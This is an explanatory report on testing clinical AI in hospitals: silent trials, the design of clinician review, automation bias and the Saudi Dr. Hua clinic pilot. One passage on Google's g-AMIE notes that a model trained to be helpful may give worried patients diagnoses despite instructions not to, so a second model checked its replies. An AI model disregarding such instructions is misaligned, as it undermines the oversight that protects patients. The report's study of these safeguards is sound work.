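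Even if the hospital samples past cases carefully, their records may include results that the system would not have had in time. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial also shows whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether the pattern of missing data changes in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical.

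### Running a silent trial

The hospital should keep the same version of the system throughout a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, calls a system kept unchanged in this way "frozen". If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the hospital will have a short trial of each version instead of a full trial of one.

Hiding the output takes some care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored its predictions where clinicians could not see them. A separate research team recorded the predictions at a hospital in Toronto. But a trial is no longer silent if a risk score appears in a column of the ward list, or if the software moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, because clinicians learn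 something from the system either way.

Silent testing is much easier before a hospital starts using the alerts. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the new Epic model went live, when an alert could prompt a clinician to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Testing both versions silently would have been better, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

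Recent silent trials have lasted from about 11 weeks at the Boston-area hospitals to six months at Great Ormond Street, where the trial covered 1,052 admissions and reported results monthly. The number of true cases matters more than the number of weeks. If a system catches 18 of 20 cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. For the sepsis alert, reaching 100 cases would take the 5,000 patients calculated earlier, and justifying less review would take far more patients. The trial should also run long enough to include nights, weekends and, for seasonal conditions, a change of season.

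Clinicians who are not treating the patients should read every missed case and a sample of the false alerts, together with someone who understands the data feed, to find out why each error happened. Errors caused by a missing blood result, a temperature in the wrong unit or an unusual illness need different fixes, and sometimes the reference standard is wrong. The reviewers may also find that the system flagged a patient whom staff overlooked. Before the trial starts, the hospital should settle with its ethics committee whether anyone will look at the output in real time and when that person must tell the treating team, because a warning may save a patient but compromises the data from that case.

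The hospital should also decide in advance what will stop the project. Reasonable grounds include sensitivity clearly below the pass mark, more alerts than staff could answer, an unexplained failure in one group of patients, and inputs that often arrive too late. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds a useful count of how often patients are of a kind the system was not built for. The results of a successful trial can also help prepare the system for use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English evaluation of software that reads chest X-rays. The team used the hidden results to choose the software's settings and to prepare the safety case, the document in which an NHS organisation sets out the risks of a new system and its controls.

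Because of the lack of guidelines that Adelaide University reported, hospitals have to settle all of this themselves, and they have few examples to follow. *STEP* cites a scoping review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries, a small number given how many AI products are on sale. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for the same method, and describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap. A hospital therefore learns little from a supplier's claim that its product "passed a silent trial" until it knows what was hidden, from whom, how many true cases there were, and which reference standard was used.

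### Kidney scans in Toronto

The most instructive published example is *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers repaired a model after it failed. The model, built at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, uses ultrasound images to estimate the chance of obstruction in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Most cases resolve without treatment, but some infants have an obstruction and need surgery. Identifying them can take years of repeated scans and sometimes invasive tests.

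On past scans the team had held back for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.90, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it silently on 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients. The AUC fell to 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was zero because the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The clinical team had set the alert threshold to aim for 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction could do serious harm. The useless model would have passed with a perfect score if sensitivity had been the only measure.

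The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new patients was the image files. The original scans were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some processed and some not. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. Age and kidney side were also plausible explanations, since the new patients were younger, 35 weeks old on average instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. No test on the old files could have revealed the file difference, and a doctor looking at the two sets of scans might not have thought it important.

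Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the old and new scans together. They then ran a second silent trial on 711 further scans from 202 patients, because a result on the scans that exposed the fault was not enough to show that the repair worked. The AUC was 0.91, sensitivity 97% and specificity 54%. This is a good result for a model intended to avoid missing obstructions, but the model would still have flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys. Since 75 of the 711 scans showed obstructed kidneys, about one flag in five would have been correct.

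The team then compared sensitivity across groups of patients. It was at least 95% in every group for which they could calculate it, and they concluded that this supported the model's overall safety. But some of the groups were very small. The 100% sensitivity for girls is based on six scans of obstructed kidneys, and a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would detect all six about one time in twenty. The team also treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, so the results are less certain than 711 scans would suggest. The reference standard was whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon and the parents.

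The researchers also gave families a questionnaire after their clinic visits. Of the 44 who replied, 68% supported using AI in their care. Some of the others feared AI would replace their contact with the doctor, and from their answers the team learned what it would have to explain before a live trial.

### Examination scores and language models

Suppliers of language models often cite their models' scores on medical licensing exams. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and usually has one correct answer, but a patient in a clinic may mention chest pain last or not at all. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that such tests catch obviously wrong answers to complete questions, whereas the danger in sorting urgent from minor cases is a plausible, confident answer given before anyone has ruled out a serious condition.

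A high average score on real patients can also hide harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where a language model was giving advice. The model's patient management advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). A hospital that measured only agreement with guidelines could have approved the system without finding them.

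The clinics were already using the system, but a hospital could have its own physicians do the same kind of review during a silent trial. The model should work from clinicians' original notes, including their abbreviations and gaps. In the Kenyan records, the model most often invented information because it misread acronyms or drug names, which tidy examination questions seldom contain. Reviewers should score the diagnosis, drug, dose and follow-up separately and grade how much harm each error could do. They should also run a sample of cases several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

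This works for a model that reads notes, but not for one that interviews the patient, because that model has to take part in the visit to ask its questions. A hospital can test an interviewing model with actors or on past transcripts, but the model's first conversations with real patients will have to be supervised, with the patients' knowledge.

### What hidden advice cannot show

A silent trial can show that a system would have given good advice, but not that clinicians would have followed it. Studies of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on visible septic shock alerts in a random order. The share of patients who received early treatment was practically the same with and without the alerts, at 39.0% and 38.9%, and the alerts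 made no material difference to how soon patients got antibiotics. A study of a different alert, TREWS, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. The trial by Scott and colleagues is the stronger test of whether alerts improve care, because the TREWS study did not randomise which alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. Clinicians who responded quickly may have been on better-staffed wards, or had patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise.

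A silent trial can still rule out some projects, because it shows how much benefit is possible. Wong and colleagues compared the time of each correct Epic alert with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood test. The alerts came a median of 1.4 hours earlier at one health system and 7.1 hours earlier at another. If they had usually come later, the hospital could have ended the project there, since an alert about a patient already on treatment is of little use.

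The hidden output can also serve as a comparison once the system goes live. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave its language model to some clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. The software logged the alerts the second group would have received, so Penda could compare what clinicians did in similar situations with and without the advice.

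## Designing the review step

Once clinicians can see a system's advice, the number of errors that reach patients depends on the reviewers as well as the software. A hospital has little control over how alert its reviewers are, but it can decide what they see, when they see it and how long they have to review it.

### Where the clinician comes in

| Form of review | What the reviewer knows | Time available | Main weakness |
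|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan without seeing the patient | The AI's notes, the transcript and the record | A few minutes, whenever the reviewer is free | The reviewer can't see what the AI failed to ask |
| Approving after an examination | All of that, plus the reviewer's own questions and findings | A normal visit | It saves little time, and the draft may steer the examination |
| Watching the AI live, with power to stop it | The conversation as it happens | Seconds or minutes per reply | A clinician has to be on duty throughout |
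| Having the AI check the clinician's own plan | The clinician's own findings, then the AI's comments | A normal visit, plus time to read the comments | It saves no time, and clinicians may ignore the comments |

The woman with pneumonia in the earlier example remembered her reaction to penicillin because a physician asked about it in person. A physician approving the same order remotely would have learned of the allergy only if the software had asked about it. Some services reduce this risk by putting the reviewer in touch with the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes K Health, a virtual clinic where a chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A clinician then reads the transcript, deals with the patient directly and can ask about anything the chatbot missed.

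The same paper describes live supervision at Alan, a telehealth company whose chatbot, Mo, answers patients' medical questions. A general practitioner has to rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from Mo, which is sensible because a patient could act on a bad reply before the doctor has checked it. Live supervision suits the first weeks of a pilot, but it needs a doctor on duty whenever the chatbot is in use.

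When the AI checks the clinician's plan, as Penda Health's AI Consult does in Kenya, the clinician has already examined the patient and made a decision. If the software misses something, the patient is usually no worse off than without it. But good results from this arrangement are little evidence of how well sign-off works, because sign-off requires clinicians to find mistakes in the AI's finished plan, which is a different task from making their own plan and considering the AI's objections.

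### Google's g-AMIE study

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google's study of its history-taking model g-AMIE, is the most detailed published test of remote approval. Until a clinician had reviewed the case, g-AMIE had to withhold any diagnosis and any recommendation of tests, treatment or lifestyle changes tailored to the patient. A second model checked every reply before the patient saw it and could rewrite it up to three times, because a model trained to be helpful may tell worried patients what is wrong with them when they ask, even if it has been instructed not to.

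Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen for reviewers, which Google calls the clinician cockpit. All of them wanted the AI's findings as a SOAP note, a standard format that separates the patient's account, measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. They also wanted to be able to edit every section of the note and check it against the patient's words in the full transcript. The finished screen shows the transcript, the note and a draft message to the patient side by side.

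Actors played 60 scripted patients, each in three typed chats: one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write up the case. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate group of physicians rated the work before and after review.

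| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by a language model | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

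The raters found no g-AMIE consultation that definitely contained advice, so the other 10% were doubtful cases. The model also invented or misreported details about as often as the clinicians did. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the supposed absence of that pain as evidence against gallbladder inflammation.

Review did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses on average. Reviewers' edits made the diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 cases and worse in 13. When a human clinician wrote the draft, edits improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of cases. The researchers suggest that regression towards the mean may partly explain this, since an unusually good draft has more room to get worse. Reviewers and raters may also have wanted different things from a note, because some reviewers were editing with billing or other clinicians in mind. The edits did improve the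 follow-up plans, and reviewers consistently corrected invented details. But this study doesn't show that a physician's approval makes a good AI diagnosis more accurate.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full typed consultation took in an earlier study. Most physicians talk to their patients instead of typing, so the time saved over an ordinary visit is unknown.

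The actors knew their symptoms and had one scripted condition with a known answer. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes have two illnesses at once. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients. The study also used typed chat, so nobody could examine the actors. The comparison put the human clinicians at a disadvantage, because they had no training in taking a history without giving advice. Stutz and Harris (2025) acknowledge in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the comparison probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly. They and all but one of the study's other authors work for Google. In interviews, reviewers said that sending the message or arranging a consultation gave them too few options. They asked to be able to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. A hospital copying the cockpit should add those options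 from the start.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones corrects 12 and lets 8 through. If the same reviewer also rejects 3% of the 980 right ones and replaces them with wrong ones, that adds about 29 errors. Patients then receive about 37 wrong recommendations, compared with 20 without review.

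The general rule needs three quantities:

- *e* is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer puts right.
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer changes for the worse.

Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*), the errors that get through plus the errors that the reviewer adds. The second figure is lower than the first only if:

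*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

In the example, *c* × *e* is 1.2% and *f* × (1 − *e*) is 2.9%, so review adds more errors than it removes. Review would break even if this reviewer changed only 12 of the 980 correct recommendations to wrong ones. Even with a reviewer who caught every error, it would break even at 20 such changes.

The rule also shows why review becomes harder to justify as the software improves. With the same reviewer:

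| Wrong before review, per 1,000 | Caught | Let through | Right ones spoilt | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 29 | 49 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 27 | 67 |

Review breaks even when the AI's error rate equals *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), here about 4.8%.

This counts all errors as equally serious, and they rarely are. In the first row, the reviewer adds about two and a half errors for each one caught. If the caught errors are penicillin prescribed to allergic patients and the added ones are slightly less suitable antibiotics, the review is well worth doing. A hospital should therefore have physicians grade the harm of each error without telling them whether the AI or the reviewer made it.

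In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

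That is a clear gain for the physicians, but a hospital considering sign-off needs to know what the physicians added to the model. The paper's counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions the model got wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right. Accepting every answer from the model would have produced 92 errors, compared with 128 after physician review. At these rates, review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 24% of the time. However, the physicians had no patient to examine, which took away their main advantage over the software.

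Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a weaker system on harder cases. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six written cases and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice. The AI's single recommendation was optimal in 31.8% of decisions, but the physicians who saw it chose an optimal treatment in 56.3%. They often did this by slightly adjusting a poor recommendation instead of discarding it, so a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" would make review less useful.

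Physicians' review clearly improved on the AI's advice in that experiment. It is less clear that the advice helped the physicians. They chose optimally 47.1% of the time without it, and the difference from their rate with it was not statistically significant. Using the records of 6,928 past patients, the researchers had estimated that the same AI's recommendations were better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. A hospital with limited reviewing time would probably gain most by using it on patients like these.

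### Judging first, and showing uncertainty

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's is probably the most popular remedy for careless approval. It stops them from adopting the AI's answer without noticing, but the evidence for it is weak. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found only one that compared judging before seeing the AI's advice with judging after. Clinicians in that study did better when they saw the advice first.

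One possible reason is that people defend an answer once they have committed to it. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first. In 61 of the 171 cases where their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they still finished with a wrong answer. Answering first did not reliably protect them from bad advice either. They switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases.

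Recording the clinician's first judgement is still useful for measurement, because it shows which decisions the AI changed. A hospital could limit the extra work by asking for it in a random tenth of cases. The hospital should not show the AI what the clinician wrote. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that a clinician's input can push a model in either direction. A model that has been given the clinician's view is therefore no longer an independent second opinion.

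Another idea is to make the advice less directive, so that physicians have to think for themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this by showing some physicians a single recommendation, some a short list of options to consider, and some a list of options to avoid. Those who saw options to avoid chose optimally in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Many of them wrote that they would rather be told what to do. Physicians who saw several options complained that the suggestions conflicted.

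Showing how certain the AI is seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without a warning system. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. The warning system showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. It also gave each recommendation a score and a red, amber or green light, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who had the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

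The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others trained on similar text may make the same one, and the reviewer would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues describe a related problem in an earlier study, where showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' performance overall but reduced it when the AI appeared highly certain. Before using such lights, a hospital should check how often green recommendations were wrong in its silent-trial cases.

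### Explanations and citations

Regulators and suppliers often treat explanations of AI predictions as the solution to over-reliance on them. The best-known early test was a trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

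Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used a standard AI model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the researchers deliberately biased the model, and explanations did not make up the loss. The explanations should have revealed the bias, because they showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

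Those explanations came from an older generation of AI, but later results are also mixed. The review by Jackson and colleagues includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

Language models can cite sources, which gives a reviewer something to check. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model was right on 93% of questions when physicians thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 66% when they thought none did. But physicians were also more likely to abandon a right answer when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the wrong one, and in only 8 of 23 when they saw some. These numbers are small, and physicians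 who already found the model's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Even so, a link to a guideline is not a sufficient safeguard. The screen should show the relevant passage next to the patient's own results, so that the reviewer can see whether it applies.

### Training and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians with AI training still follow bad advice. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

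The physicians given faulty advice on three cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given good advice on the same cases scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points in each. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from the help that good advice gave the second group.

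The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The same is true of a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which gave some of 60 trained physicians access to a language model. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk, credits an "AI literacy intervention" with a gain of 27.5 percentage points, but a trial that randomised access to the model measures how much the model helps trained physicians, not how much the training helps. Experience is not a full defence either, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*

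Hospitals should still teach reviewers where the system fails and how to override it, but they should not count this training as a control that catches a known share of errors.

Planting test errors in the reviewer's queue would measure that share directly. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The trials in Pakistan planted errors to study over-reliance, but did not test whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert. It might, because reviewers find it hard to keep looking for errors that rarely appear. At an error rate of 2%, a physician who signs 40 recommendations a day sees, on average, less than one wrong recommendation a day.

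A hospital that tries this should tell reviewers that test cases exist, and it should use fictitious patients in those cases so that a missed error can't reach a pharmacy. It should also avoid judging individual reviewers on a few cases, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planted errors measure only *c*, so to estimate *f*, the hospital needs independent physicians to score a sample of the recommendations that reviewers changed.

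### Signs of failing review

Some failures are visible in the software's log long before anyone has measured accuracy, and the first is approval within seconds. A 400-word note takes most people well over a minute to read, and physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per decision. A reviewer who regularly approves such notes in five seconds is not reading them. The hospital should check the spread of approval times as well as the average, and whether approvals speed up near the end of a shift. A quick signature can be legitimate if the physician has just examined the patient and already reached the same conclusion, so short times are stronger evidence of a problem when approval is remote.

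The second sign is that reviewers make almost no edits. Reviewers of g-AMIE's and the clinicians' drafts thought that about 40% of sections needed a clinically relevant change. If drafts of similar quality go through a clinic unedited, its reviewers are either much less demanding or inattentive. A high rate of edits does not prove that review is good, because the g-AMIE results show that many edits only shorten the text or make it worse.

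An override rate that doesn't vary with case difficulty is the clearest sign that review isn't working. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of good advice. That reviewer would override about 2% of recommendations in easy cases and 7% in hard ones. If the logged rate is 2% in both, the reviewer is probably not responding to the content of the advice. The hospital should define "hard" in advance using facts in the record, such as the number of long-term illnesses or abnormal results.

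Comparing notes written with and without AI can reveal copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports such a test in a trial with real patients. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, which the researchers took as strong evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring about the group as a whole, but the test might miss a few physicians who copied, or those who accepted the chatbot's diagnosis and wrote it up in their own words.

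The form's design can also cause these patterns. Modi (2026) points out in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that if clinicians must justify an override but not an acceptance, following the AI may feel safer than using their own judgement. Accepting and overriding should take about the same effort. A hospital that needs reasons for overrides could let clinicians choose from a short list, and also ask them to justify a random sample of acceptances.

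### The reviewer's workload

Whether AI saves time depends on the task and the user. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 without one, but were far more likely to list the right diagnosis. A 2024 trial of 50 physicians, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found no significant difference in time per case (519 seconds with a language model and 565 without).

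Review can be tiring even when it is quick. Physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases found editing mentally demanding, partly because its notes were much longer than the clinicians'. They wanted bullet points instead of long paragraphs, and a clear statement of where the patient was receiving care. Modi describes other work that rarely appears in a hospital's productivity figures, such as checking the data behind a risk score, acknowledging obvious alerts and documenting disagreement. In one study Modi cites, clinicians who received more alerts reported more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate.

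Modi's main remedy is to remove old tasks before adding new ones. If the AI's note replaces the physician's own, the physician should not have to write both. If two products warn about the same patient, the hospital should remove one of the warnings.

The hospital can then work out whether it has enough staff. At 106 seconds each, 1,000 recommendations take about 29 hours of physicians' time. In the example with 20 wrong recommendations and 12 caught, that is nearly two and a half hours per error caught, without accounting for any errors the reviewers introduce. This could be a good use of time if the errors are dangerous rather than mostly trivial. If physicians don't have enough hours for the reviews, the hospital should put fewer patients through the system, because asking reviewers to work faster would probably lower the catch rate.

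## Supervised pilots in the Gulf

A clinic in eastern Saudi Arabia uses remote approval with real patients, an arrangement Google tested with actors. The Shanghai company Synyi AI and Almoosa Health Group, a Saudi hospital operator, opened the clinic in the Al-Ahsa region in April 2025 as a free pilot. An AI system called Dr. Hua interviews each patient and proposes a diagnosis and treatment, and a doctor approves the plan, normally without seeing the patient. Neither company has published results that would let outsiders judge how well this works. In the United Arab Emirates, newer AI tools reach far more people, but most of these tools gather or summarise information and leave the decision to the treating doctor.

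### A visit to the Al-Ahsa clinic

The patient describes their symptoms on a tablet, and Dr. Hua asks follow-up questions. Mathur, drawing on a Bloomberg report in *World's first AI medical clinic opens in Saudi Arabia with Dr Hua*, writes that human assistants take X-rays and cardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and the AI analyses them and drafts a treatment plan. The assistants also use digital stethoscopes and instruments for viewing the throat, according to Mammoth Times' *Saudi Arabia Pilots World’s First Clinic Led by Autonomous AI Physician*, a promotional release. Patients can use Arabic or English.

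A doctor then reviews the plan and signs it "without seeing the patient", as EnterpriseAM puts it. Doctors stay on hand for emergencies and for problems the AI can't handle. Synyi calls the doctors "safety gatekeepers" in a statement quoted by Madhyamam.

The assistants give this clinic an advantage over typed chat because they can collect findings that a patient could not describe. How much these findings help the reviewing doctor depends on what the screen shows. For example, to check the AI's conclusion that the lungs are clear, the doctor needs to be able to play the recording of the patient's chest rather than only read the conclusion.

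Like any remote reviewer, the doctor still can't tell what the AI failed to ask. According to the release, separate AI subsystems check each conclusion before the doctor does. They may catch a diagnosis that doesn't fit the notes, but if they work from the same interview, they won't discover an allergy that nobody asked about. Since a doctor is already in the building, the clinic could catch many of these omissions by having a person ask every patient the same few questions about allergies, current medicines, pregnancy and trouble breathing.

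Dr. Hua started with about 30 respiratory conditions, including asthma and sore throat. Even this narrow task carries risk, because patients arrive with symptoms and their illness may not be on the list. A cough with breathlessness can come from heart failure or a blood clot in the lungs, but a system built for 30 conditions may choose the closest match on its list. Mathur does not explain who identifies patients whose illness falls outside the list. A nurse at the door with a written checklist would be a safer choice for this than the AI.

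The release also says that doctors can supervise several consultations at once, and any saving would come from this. But if three consultations finish together and each review takes five minutes, the last patient waits ten minutes before the doctor opens their plan, and longer if an emergency calls the doctor away. The clinic has not published how long its doctors spend on each plan or how many plans they change.

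Synyi calls the clinic "unmanned" and rates it "high autonomy", the fourth level on its own scale. Under the American Medical Association's classification, it would be at Level I, the lowest level of autonomous AI, because a doctor must approve every plan.

### The 0.3% error rate

Synyi says that Dr. Hua had an error rate below 0.3%. News reports widely repeat the figure but differ on where it came from. Ata, in *Inside Saudi Arabia’s AI doctor clinic*, attributes it to "internal testing", and Mathur attributes it to a testing phase before the current trial. Bridgemena's *Synyi AI Launches World’s First AI-Powered Medical Clinic in Saudi Arabia* presents it as an early result of the pilot.

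The first two are more likely, because the clinic had seen only a few dozen patients when the figure appeared. Even one error in 300 cases is more than 0.3%, so the pilot could have produced a rate below 0.3% only by recording no errors. A system that is wrong in 5% of cases would still get through 36 patients without an error about one time in six. The figure therefore almost certainly describes how Dr. Hua performed before it was used with the clinic's patients.

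Synyi has not said publicly what it counted as an error, and the definition could greatly change the result. Suppose an AI system's leading diagnosis is wrong in 60 of 1,000 test cases. In 40 of those, the treatment would have been the same, for example because the system mistook one viral infection for another. In 17, the patient would have had the wrong treatment but come to little harm. In the other three, the harm would have been serious. A company could accurately report an error rate of 6%, 2% or 0.3%, depending on whether it counted all wrong diagnoses, only those that led to the wrong treatment, or only those that caused serious harm. The same problem arose with real records for the Kenyan model described earlier, whose advice almost always agreed with guidelines but was sometimes harmful.

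The number of cases and how they were chosen are also unpublished. If the cases came from past records at Chinese hospitals, where Synyi does most of its business, they would test Dr. Hua on different patients, medicines and languages from those in Al-Ahsa. Written cases would be even easier, because someone has already asked the right questions.

"Internal testing" suggests that Synyi itself decided which of Dr. Hua's answers were wrong. For another product, which assesses the risk of blood clots, Synyi reports a "success rate" of about 94%, counting a recommendation as a success if the doctor followed it. Nothing shows that Synyi scored Dr. Hua in the same way. If it did, the 0.3% would be the rate at which doctors overrode the system, which doesn't prove that its answers were accurate.

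It is also unclear whether the figure describes Dr. Hua's drafts or the plans that doctors had approved. The Mammoth Times release separately claims that the pilot recorded "zero significant clinical errors". It credits this to the clinic's safeguards, which include the doctor's approval, so the claim covers the AI and the doctors together. The release does not give the number of patients or define "significant".

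Most colds and sore throats get better whatever the treatment, so few patients would come back to report a wrong diagnosis. A clinic that wanted to find its errors would have to phone patients a week or two later and check whether any had gone to another hospital. OECD's *Pioneering AI Clinic in Saudi Arabia Raises Future Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, notes no reports of harm. The entry dates from about a month after the clinic opened, which was probably too early for a serious but uncommon problem to have appeared.

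The pilot could produce a much better figure with little extra work, because it has a doctor on site. For a random tenth of patients, the doctor could examine the patient and write down a diagnosis and plan before opening Dr. Hua's. An outside panel would then score both plans without knowing which was which, using the full notes and a follow-up call. If the clinic saw 20 patients a day, this would give about 500 comparisons in a year. The comparisons would show how often Dr. Hua is wrong before review, how often a doctor who sees the patient is wrong, and which kinds of mistake each makes. The clinic could also count how often the remote reviewer caught Dr. Hua's errors, provided the reviewer was a different doctor who didn't know which patients were in the sample.

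### Approval and expansion since 2025

Synyi and Almoosa designed the pilot to generate data for regulatory approval in Saudi Arabia, according to The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic*. In May 2025, Synyi's chief executive, Zhang Shaodian, hoped to have clearance within 18 months, by November 2026. By early December 2026, no approval of Dr. Hua had become public and no results from the clinic had been published.

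The Saudi Food and Drug Authority has approved other diagnostic AI. Hassan (2026), in *SFDA approves Saudi-developed AI-enabled medical software for dental and ophthalmic diagnosis*, reported one such approval in September. That software has a narrower task than Dr. Hua, which interviews patients and proposes their treatment, so a longer wait for Dr. Hua would not be surprising. The chief executive's 18-month forecast was also optimistic. The delay alone is little reason to think the pilot has gone badly.

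Expansion has been slower than planned. Ata reported that Synyi intended to cover up to 50 respiratory, digestive and skin diseases within a year and to open clinics at other Saudi hospitals. At the end of 2025 the company said it covered 33 diseases, and it still describes the system as in testing. It has spent RMB 3.8 million (about US$500,000) developing its most autonomous products, including the clinic. That is a modest sum if it has to pay for a clinical trial as well as the software.

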